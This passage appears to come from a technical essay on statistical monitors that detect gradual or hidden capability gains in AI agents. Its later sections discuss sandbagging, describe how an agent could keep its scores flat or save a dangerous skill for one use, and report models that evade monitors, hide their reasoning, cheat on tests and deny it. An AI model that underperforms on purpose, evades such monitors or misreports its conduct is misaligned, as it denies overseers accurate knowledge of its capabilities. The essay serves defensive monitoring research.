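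With a 200-task window, this CUSUM accumulates evidence only if the score rises by more than 0.005 standard deviations per task, or about five points a day for the agent. A longer window or a CUSUM designed for a smaller jump would lower that limit. But for any fixed window and target jump size, the sum still tends to fall if the improvement is slow enough.

An adaptive baseline also weakens the evidence of a sudden jump. If the agent's pass rate rises from 60% to 80%, the new results gradually replace the old ones in the baseline window, and after 200 tasks the difference has disappeared. By then, the expected evidence from the jump totals only about 6 nats, less than the 9.2 nats needed for a false-alarm interval of 10,000 tasks. The monitor could still catch the jump through a lucky run of passes, but the expected evidence reaches the threshold only if the window is at least 300 tasks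 long.

A baseline that includes every result so far has a similar problem. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* describes "test-time contamination", in which scores from after a change enter the reference data and make later scores look ordinary. The paper's remedy is to compare every new score with the same fixed set of old ones.

Even with fixed reference data, a detector that learns how to bet from a long, uneventful record can react slowly. One earlier method of this kind took a median of 24 observations to detect a sudden rise of one standard deviation, but 216 when 4,000 ordinary observations came first. The new method starts a fresh betting strategy at every observation, so a long quiet period slows it much less. After the same 4,000 observations, it detected 90% of these rises within 72 more observations.

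The experiments also included gradual changes of 0.015 to 0.05 standard deviations per observation. The formula above gives a delay of about 63 observations at the slowest rate and 28 at the fastest, so we can learn little from these tests about gains that take months. The paper's theory of detection delay assumes an abrupt change.

### When agents are supposed to learn

A detector with a fixed baseline also raises alarms about learning that the operator wants. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) studied this problem in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, using a simulated group of five language-model agents. The agents shared information and answered 50 questions. The correct answers to ten of them changed from time to time. Agents that never updated their stored answers soon fell to about 20% accuracy on those ten, while agents that kept learning did much better.

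The researchers combined all the agents' answers into one number that showed how the group's behaviour was changing. They tracked it with a control chart, a factory quality-control tool that raises an alarm when a measurement moves too far from its usual average. A chart with a fixed baseline kept raising alarms as the agents learned, while one based on the previous 200 steps adapted to the learning and raised few.

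They then made one agent reply with a stock phrase instead of answering properly. The adaptive chart detected a quick switch but largely missed a slow one, because its band moved with the change. The other agents' accuracy fell gradually and stayed lower.

Helm and colleagues prove that the alarm rate returns to normal once a lasting shift fills the adaptive chart's window. They also prove that, under certain assumptions and with enough hostile agents, a hostile change can be slow enough to keep the alarm rate close to normal and still add up to a large, though bounded, effect. Accumulating evidence with a CUSUM doesn't solve the problem if its baseline also comes from recent data. Helm and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that no monitor can both ignore legitimate learning and detect every hostile drift.

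The proofs assume independent measurements with a stable distribution, and the researchers acknowledge that their simulations don't meet this condition. The number plotted at each step also depended partly on later data, so the experiment wasn't a live test of monitoring. To save money, the researchers replaced the language model with a simpler program in the repeated runs that measured alarm rates. Still, the adaptive chart's weakness comes from how it calculates its baseline, so more realistic agents wouldn't remove it.

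Xie cites this work as a reason fixed baselines may be inadequate for agents that learn. The result is less discouraging for a capability monitor, because an agent that has learned to solve more tasks has become more capable. The monitor can report the gain and leave people to decide whether the learning was legitimate. If the agent improves by one point a day, the operator has to review it about every 19 days, and at a tenth of a point a day, about every three months. That seems a reasonable amount of work for a system whose safeguards depend on what it can do.

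Changes in the tasks would still cause false alarms, as they do with sudden jumps. The operator can let the baseline adapt to the tasks without letting it adapt to the agent's ability. *WATCH* (2025) describes monitors that adjust to mild changes in a system's inputs but still raise an alarm if the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes. For an agent, such a change would be a higher success rate on requests of the same difficulty.

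### Thresholds and failures before the alarm

Some experiments suggest that a system can't detect drift below a certain speed. In *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, Hong (2026) studied four simulated robots whose sensor readings gradually became less accurate. Detecting this loss of perception is similar to detecting a gain in ability. Each robot had a neural network that predicted its next sensor readings, and a monitor checked for unusually large prediction errors.

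The robots ran normally for 300 steps, and then the readings drifted for up to 700 more. In the main test, the error in the readings grew by ε at every step. As Hong increased ε, the share of runs with an alarm rose sharply from almost none to almost all. The threshold at which this happened depended on the robot and the detector's sensitivity. It ranged from 0.0003 to 0.004 for the two-legged HalfCheetah, and from 0.007 to 0.012 for the one-legged Hopper. Larger prediction networks made smaller errors but left the thresholds almost unchanged, because the detectors measured each prediction error relative to the network's normal variation.

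Hong interprets the threshold as the point below which the system treats drift as normal variation. A simpler partial explanation is that the test ended before slow drifts had grown large enough to detect. These detectors used a fixed baseline from before the drift, so a slow drift would have become easier to see if the runs had continued.

The formula for a steady rise shows why the transition can be sharp. After 700 steps, a rise of 0.0002 standard deviations per step gives 2.3 nats of evidence, too little to trigger an alarm with γ = 10,000. A rise four times as fast gives about 37 nats. A test of fixed length can therefore produce a sharp threshold, even though a slower rise would trigger an alarm in a longer test.

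In some runs, the Hopper robot fell over before the detector raised an alarm. At ε = 0.05, it fell after 25 steps of drift on average, while the detector needed about 50 to raise an alarm. Drift didn't cause every fall, since Hopper fell in about half of its runs even with almost no drift. Still, the result shows that a detector that works well in the long run can be too slow to prevent a failure.

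An AI agent can likewise become dangerous before the alarm goes off. Suppose it becomes dangerous at a success rate of 70%. If it starts at 60% and gains one point a day, it reaches 70% after 10 days, but a monitor that checks 20 tasks a day raises the alarm only after 19. With 200 tasks a day, the alarm comes after about 9 days, just before the agent reaches 70%. If the agent gains only a tenth of a point a day, 20 tasks a day are enough, because the alarm comes after 88 days and the agent becomes dangerous after about 100. A fixed baseline therefore protects better against slow gains than against fast ones, provided the operator keeps it long enough.

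Hong also tested sensor errors that rose and fell in a regular cycle of 100 steps. No detector noticed them at any value of ε, and Hong concludes that periodic drift is fundamentally invisible to monitors of prediction error. In one comparison at ε = 0.01, steady drift made the prediction-error signal about 200 times as strong as normal, while periodic drift had no visible effect. But the comparison is uneven, because after 700 steps the steady error has grown to 700ε (7 in this case), while the periodic error never exceeds ε (0.01).

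Size may not explain the whole result. For Ant, a four-legged robot, the thresholds correspond to steady errors that reached 0.07 to 0.7 by the end of a run, yet the detectors missed a periodic error that peaked at 0.5. Hong attributes this to positive and negative errors cancelling out. That is doubtful because the monitor squares the prediction errors, so a deviation in either direction can increase the squared error. A fairer test would give both kinds of drift the same maximum size.

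An agent's ability could also vary in a cycle, for example if its operator gives it more computation at night. If it attempts equal numbers of tasks by day and by night, and solves 50% by day and 70% by night, its daily average stays at 60%. A monitor that tracks only daily totals would show no change. One that is given the schedule could detect the pattern in about 440 tasks, or 22 days at 20 tasks a day.

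Hong dismisses CUSUM for this kind of monitoring because it gave false alarms in more than 95% of runs without drift. The prediction errors varied over time even when nothing was wrong, but standard CUSUM assumes a stable baseline. This is a reason to test a detector on long records of normal operation before using it, and to replace its model of normal behaviour if it raises too many false alarms.

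### Detectors designed for gradual change

*A Change-dynamic Model for the Online Detection of Gradual Change* (Browne, 2022) presents a detector that models a change as having a beginning, a steady slope and an end. After each observation, it updates the probability that a gradual change has started or finished. In simulations, the data's average fell by 0.04 standard deviations per observation for 100 observations. This detector detected the start after 22 or 23 observations on average, depending on the alarm threshold, while two detectors designed for sudden changes took 53 to 65.

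Part of this advantage comes from the choice of competitors. One was designed to detect a sudden fall of four standard deviations, the full size of the change. Such a detector gains evidence only once the average has fallen more than halfway, which took 50 observations. By a similar calculation, a CUSUM designed for a change of one standard deviation would start gaining evidence after only about 34. The other competitor wasn't given the size of the change. Browne thinks it was slow because its estimate of the new average included data from before and early in the change.

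A clearer advantage is that Browne's method also detected when the change stopped, after an average of 30 to 36 observations. Neither of the other two methods did so in any of the 30 runs. An operator could use this to decide when an agent's abilities have settled enough to justify running a full set of tests. However, Browne gave the detector the true slope to within 10%. A wider range gave similar results but longer delays.

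*Robust Outlier Detection and Low-Latency Concept Drift Adaptation for Data Stream Regression* (2025) presents another detector that distinguishes sudden from gradual changes and identifies when a gradual change ends. It then resets its running statistics to focus on recent data. This helps a system adapt quickly, but a capability monitor should also keep the old record as evidence of how much the system has improved.

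ADWIN, a widely used method for data that change over time, adjusts the length of its window of recent observations. The window grows while its older and newer parts have similar averages. When the averages differ too much, ADWIN drops the oldest data. *Finite-time Analysis of Globally Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits* (Komiyama, Fouché and Honda, 2021) corrected the original mathematical analysis and extended it to gradual changes. If the average changes by at most b per observation, the window grows to a length of order b^(−2/3), so it is longer when change is slower. The delay in detecting a steady rise against a fixed baseline depends on the slope of the rise in the same way.

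An operator who looks at each ADWIN alarm separately could still miss the total size of a long, steady gain. The gain would set off a series of alarms, each for a small improvement over the data still in the window, and the operator might dismiss every one. Alippi, Boracchi and Roveri (2011), in *An Effective Just-in-Time Adaptive Classifier for Gradual Concept Drifts*, describe a related problem in systems that learn to classify data. Their earlier detector treated a gradual change as a series of separate ones, so the system discarded useful training examples too often.

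Their solution was to treat a steady trend as normal and raise an alarm when the trend changes. For an agent that is always learning, this can detect acceleration, much like the two-line fits that developers apply to capability indices. The monitor needs a long record to estimate the trend. With 200 tasks, the standard error of the slope is 0.0012 standard deviations per task, which is larger than the slope of 0.001 in the earlier example. With 1,000 tasks, it falls to 0.00011.

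A monitor that treats a trend as normal won't flag gains that follow it, however large they become. The agent could go from 60% to 90% at its usual pace without setting off an alarm. The operator therefore still needs a fixed baseline or a fixed limit on the agent's ability.

### Keeping baselines of several ages

The operator can combine the advantages of fixed and adaptive baselines by keeping several baselines of different ages. Suppose the monitor compares an agent's performance now with its performance a week, two months and six months ago. If the agent gains a tenth of a point a day, the differences are 0.7, 6 and 18 points. Ordinary variation would hide the first, but the third is nearly as large as a jump from 60% to 80%. After a sudden jump of that size, the agent would score about 20 points above all three baselines, so comparing the differences also helps show when the gain happened.

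The baselines can be stored scores on anchor tasks, or frozen copies of the whole system, including its notes and tools. For a rise of one point a day, running four detectors instead of one increases the detection delay only slightly, from 381 tasks to about 399.

To catch a gradual gain, a detector needs a baseline from before the gain began. *Finite-Cadence Refresh Equilibria for Streaming Prior-Anchored Ridge* (2026) describes a detector that compares a fast and a slow running average of prediction errors. When drift begins, the fast average moves first, which opens a gap between the two. If the drift outlasts the slow average's memory, which is 20,000 observations by default, the gap closes as both averages settle at about the same level. The agent's monitor, which uses three rolling baselines, has the same weakness because even the oldest baseline eventually contains only results from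 the improved agent.

The operator can avoid this by permanently keeping a baseline from the last time people fully assessed what the agent could do. Yudkowsky's counter of improvements since a programmer's last approval was based on a similar idea. After a review, people can set a new baseline for future alarms, but they should also keep the original, because three successive gains of nine points might each seem acceptable yet together take the agent from 60% to 87%.

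A permanent baseline needs maintenance. Li checks a grader by having it rescore stored answers. This can show whether the grader is slowly becoming more lenient, as long as the operator always compares the new scores with the original ones and not with last month's.

A gain that continues for long enough can also saturate the anchor tasks, and the operator then has to introduce harder ones. The agent, or a frozen copy of it, should attempt both sets for a while so that the operator can put the difficulties of all the tasks on the same scale. If the operator started a new record with only the harder tasks, the agent's score might drop from 95% to 50%, and the new record would no longer show its earlier progress.

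## Can a detector catch a gain that is being hidden?

A hidden gain may never appear in test results, whereas a slow gain keeps growing in them until a monitor with a fixed baseline detects it. Someone outside the system could tamper with the measurements, for instance by changing stored scores. The system could also underperform on purpose during tests, which researchers call sandbagging. Or training could unintentionally teach a system to look unchanged. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) describe two ways this might happen in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. A developer who tries to remove a dangerous skill from a model may only suppress it, and one who trains a model to stop refusing requests may get a model that complies but does the work badly.

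An operator can guard against tampering by keeping separate copies of the record, since the system's real results are still accurate. Deliberate underperformance is harder to guard against because it changes the results themselves.

### When the evidence is missing

Suppose the agent becomes able to solve 80% of its tasks, but its monitored success rate rises only from 60% to 61%. D is then about 0.0002 nats per task, compared with 0.0915 if the monitored rate had risen to 80%. With a false-alarm interval of 10,000 tasks, the delay bound ln γ / D is about 44,000 tasks, or six years at 20 tasks a day.

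As before, this formula overstates the delay of a detector tuned to exactly that interval. Its delay would be about 3,600 tasks. But that detector would raise alarms only about three times as often after the change as before it, compared with more than 150 times as often with the full rise to 80%.

If the monitored rate stays at exactly 60%, D is zero. The results have the same distribution before and after the gain, so a rule that raises a false alarm every 10,000 tasks will take just as long to raise an alarm after the gain, and will do so only by chance. No threshold can fix this, and lowering it only makes false alarms more frequent, because the results contain no information about the gain.

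### What it costs to hide a gain

To keep its monitored success rate down, an agent has to fail tasks it could have solved. If it could solve 80% of its tasks but solves only 61%, it gives up 190 successes in every 1,000 tasks. If the operator grades just 50 of those tasks, chosen at random, and the agent can't tell which ones, it has to hold back on all 1,000 to keep its score down.

A longer record forces the agent to give up more of its gain. For small changes, the evidence grows with the number of tasks multiplied by the square of the visible rise in success rate. To keep the expected evidence below 9.2 nats over 10,000 tasks, the agent can let its success rate rise by only about 2.1 points, which means solving about 210 extra tasks of a possible 2,000. Over 100,000 tasks, it would solve about 665 extra of a possible 20,000, so the share of the gain it can use falls from about a tenth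 to a thirtieth.

This works only if the baseline is very precise. A baseline estimated from 200 old tasks is too uncertain to reveal a two-point rise, but one estimated from 10,000 has a standard error of only about half a point.

A system may lose nothing by deliberately failing a separate test. If its training or goals give it a reason to do real work well, it has more to lose by hiding a gain when that work is measured. Measuring real work helps less with dangerous skills that ordinary work never requires. An agent that writes accounting software loses nothing by concealing an ability to break into computer networks, and it could save that ability for a single occasion.

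If the agent underperforms only on tests, the operator can compare its success rates on tests and at work. With 100 tasks in each set, drawn at random from the same pool, rates of 60% on tests and 80% at work would differ by about three standard errors.

*In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) gives some support for measuring practical work. Models underperformed when given cues about the consequences of a test, even though they had not been trained to deceive. On programming tasks, however, they wrote in their reasoning that they intended to underperform and then produced correct code. The paper suggests that this intention is harder to act on when the code has to run. But Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* that the OpenAI model was holding back on the kind of practical work developers use to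 make AI safer.

### Designing for the change that is hardest to see

An operator who doesn't know what a change will look like can still narrow down the possibilities. *Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection* (Unnikrishnan, Veeravalli and Meyn, 2009) applies this idea, called robust quickest detection, to cases where the distributions before and after the change are uncertain. The operator specifies a class of possible distributions for each period, finds the pair that is hardest to tell apart (the least favourable distributions), and runs an ordinary CUSUM designed for that pair.

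The method works if every other permitted pair is at least as easy for this CUSUM as the pair it is built for. This means its log-likelihood ratios tend to be no higher before the change, and no lower after it, than they are under that pair. Unnikrishnan and colleagues prove that, under this and some technical conditions, no rule with the same false-alarm guarantee has a shorter worst-case delay by Lorden's measure.

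In the paper's main example, scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the average rises by between 0.1 and 3. The least favourable rise is 0.1. The table shows the average delays in simulations with a false-alarm interval of 1,000 observations.

| True rise (standard deviations) | CUSUM that knows the rise | Robust CUSUM | Generalised likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 243 | 243 | 496 |
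| 0.4 | 43 | 56 | 57 |
| 1.0 | 10.5 | 21.5 | 12.4 |

The robust CUSUM takes twice as long as necessary to detect a large rise. But it detects the smallest rise twice as fast as the generalised likelihood ratio, which searches for the rise that best fits the data.

The same approach can protect against false records. Unnikrishnan and colleagues also consider the case where a small share of the observations could come from any distribution. The resulting CUSUM limits how much any one observation can change its running total, so a few extreme values can't cause an alarm by themselves. In simulations with no false observations, allowing for 5% to be false lengthened the delay from about 9 observations to 15. Allowing for 0.5% lengthened it only from 10.4 to 11.3.

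This works against an outsider who can alter a few records, but not against an agent that can control every result. If the permitted changes include one that leaves the success rate at 60%, the least favourable distribution is the baseline and D is zero. *Distributionally Robust Quickest Change Detection using Wasserstein Uncertainty Sets* (2023) defines the permitted class by the distance between distributions, and its method also needs the baseline to lie outside that class. The operator therefore needs an independent reason to believe that a gain will have a visible effect of at least a certain size.

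### When some of the measurements are false

That reason could come from several sources of evidence, if neither the system nor an outsider can control all of them. *Byzantine Fault Tolerant Distributed Quickest Change Detection* (2013) introduced this problem for networks of sensors. In computer science, a "Byzantine" component is one that may send false reports. The original method dealt with one corrupt sensor by waiting until two different sensors had raised an alarm.

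*Efficient Byzantine Sequential Change Detection* (Fellouris, Bayraktar and Lai, 2016) extended the theory to several corrupt sensors. The operator chooses M, the largest number of sensors that might be corrupt. One of the paper's detectors runs a CUSUM on every sensor, discards the M highest sums after each round of observations, and raises an alarm when the total of the rest reaches a threshold.

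Corrupt sensors can't cause a false alarm by themselves, because if all M report very high values, the detector discards them. After a real change, they can do most damage by keeping their sums at zero. The detector then discards M honest sums instead. Each corrupt sensor therefore costs the operator an honest sensor's evidence as well as its own. If B honest sensors respond to the change, the delay at long false-alarm intervals is about

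ln γ / ((B − M) × D)

Suppose an operator has five independent sources of evidence about the agent, and each uncompromised source would show a rise from 60% to 80%. With γ = 10,000, the formula gives these delays.

| Sources that may be corrupt (M) | Honest sources that show the rise (B) | Delay (rounds) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 |
| 1 | 4 | 34 |
| 2 | 3 | 101 |
| 3 | 2 | No guarantee |

With two corrupt sources, the operator does no better than with a single source known to be honest. Fellouris and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that no method can improve on the formula. *Asymptotic Optimality in Byzantine Distributed Quickest Change Detection* (2019) later studied which methods are optimal when corrupt sensors work together.

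The guarantee holds even if the adversary knows exactly when the change happened and sees all the honest data. But it assumes that honest sources are independent, that more than M of them respond to the change, and that the operator has not set M too low.

For an AI system, the assumption most likely to fail is that enough sources are uncorrupted. If an agent recognises tests and underperforms on them, a hundred tests are all corrupted at once, so they don't count as a hundred separate sensors. Adding more tests of the same kind doesn't help, and neither does a grader that runs on the same model or a log that the agent can edit. The operator needs sources that would fail for different reasons, such as results from real work, tests after extra training, signals inside the network and checks by people.

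### Do models underperform on capability tests?

Much of the early evidence showed that models can underperform when they have been given a reason to. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on AI "scheming", describes two of these experiments. In one, researchers told a model to answer incorrectly if a correct answer might provide dangerous information. In the other, researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematical research and told it that nobody would deploy it if it got more than half of the answers right. The model scored lower and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. These experiments provide little evidence of how often models underperform without such a prompt.

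Developers have also looked for underperformance in their own safety tests. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's description of one check, in which a model reviewed a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from tests of dangerous capabilities. Mowshowitz says Anthropic thought a model was unlikely to underperform on purpose without ever mentioning it in its reasoning. If a review of this size finds nothing, underperformance could still occur in up to about 0.3% of transcripts, or more often if the reviewer can't recognise it.

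In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its monitoring had found no sandbagging by Claude Mythos 5.1. However, the model was among the best Anthropic had tested at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning and at completing covert side tasks without detection. Anthropic took this as weak evidence that the model might be harder to monitor, which also makes the lack of visible sandbagging less reassuring. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), indicate that the trend extends beyond one company and that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

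Another approach is to show that a model can't hide anything. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness* tests whether a model can work out facts about its deployment and reason about how to get around oversight. A model that fails these tests very likely can't scheme successfully, and the paper makes this argument for the Gemini models of the time. But a model that could already hide its abilities might fail the tests on purpose. The argument is therefore most convincing if the developer starts testing while its models are clearly too weak to fail deliberately, and repeats the tests often enough to catch a jump in these skills.

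### How much independent measurement reveals

Psychologists who assess brain injuries have a test for people who exaggerate their symptoms. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) explains that someone who really can't answer multiple-choice questions will do about as well as a guesser. Someone who does significantly worse must know the right answers and be avoiding them. On 100 questions with four options each, a guesser scores 17 or lower only about 4% of the time.

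The below-chance test did not work on small language models that researchers had told to underperform. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) reports that the models did not score significantly below chance in any of 12 conditions. They tended to favour certain answer positions instead, which could be a warning sign. The test also can't catch a system that keeps its score at its old level of 60%, because that is far above chance.

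Taylor and colleagues ran a more demanding trial. One team trained five models, two of which underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The password let the researchers confirm what each model could really do. A second team had 160 person-hours to find the underperforming models by reading their answers, varying the prompts and examining their internal signals. It classified only one of the five correctly, missing one underperforming model and wrongly flagging all three normal ones. Internal signals were more informative than the models' answers, but they produced false alarms.

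The second team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of both underperforming models. The team still classified only two of the five models correctly, because the same training sometimes improved normal models too. Training on different tasks did not work. Taylor and colleagues warn that models with a password may be easier to restore than models that come to underperform on their own. They also warn that their sample was too small to estimate how often any method succeeds.

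A developer looking for a jump can reduce false alarms by giving the same training to the new system and a frozen copy of the old one. Suppose both versions score 60% beforehand, and the training raises the old one to 65% and the new one to 82%. The new version then leads by 17 points, a gap the ordinary test did not show. It may have been underperforming on purpose, or it may just learn faster from examples. Either way, the developer now knows that a little training makes the new version much more capable than the old one, and can set safeguards accordingly.

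Developers can also weaken a detector by using it too often to choose between models. Suppose a detector catches 90% of hidden gains, and a developer rejects each version that sets it off and trains another. If 20 successive versions all have a hidden gain and the detector's errors are independent, there is an 88% chance that at least one will pass. This can happen without anyone intending it. Rewarding a model during training for not setting off the detector could have the same effect. The developer should keep some measurements out of both training and selection, and treat a run of rejected versions as evidence that the one that finally passes may also have a hidden gain.

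### Why the system's own report is weakest here

Barkan and colleagues found that models often make honest mistakes about their abilities, and a monitor can correct for such an error if it stays the same. When a system hides a gain, the error in its self-report changes at the same moment as its ability. If the system used to forecast 85% and solve 60%, it can keep forecasting 85% and deliberately keep solving 60% after the jump. The gap between score and forecast stays at −0.25, so the monitor detects nothing unusual. The forecast and the test score both come from the same system, so they aren't independent sources.

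Asking the system directly may not help either. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five models AISI tested were caught cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. Cheating raises a score, whereas hiding a gain lowers it, but the denials show that what a model says about its own conduct can be false even when evaluators have evidence against it. An admission would still be useful, because a system that is hiding a gain has little reason to report one, but a denial is much weaker evidence, because an honest system with no gain to report would give the same answer.
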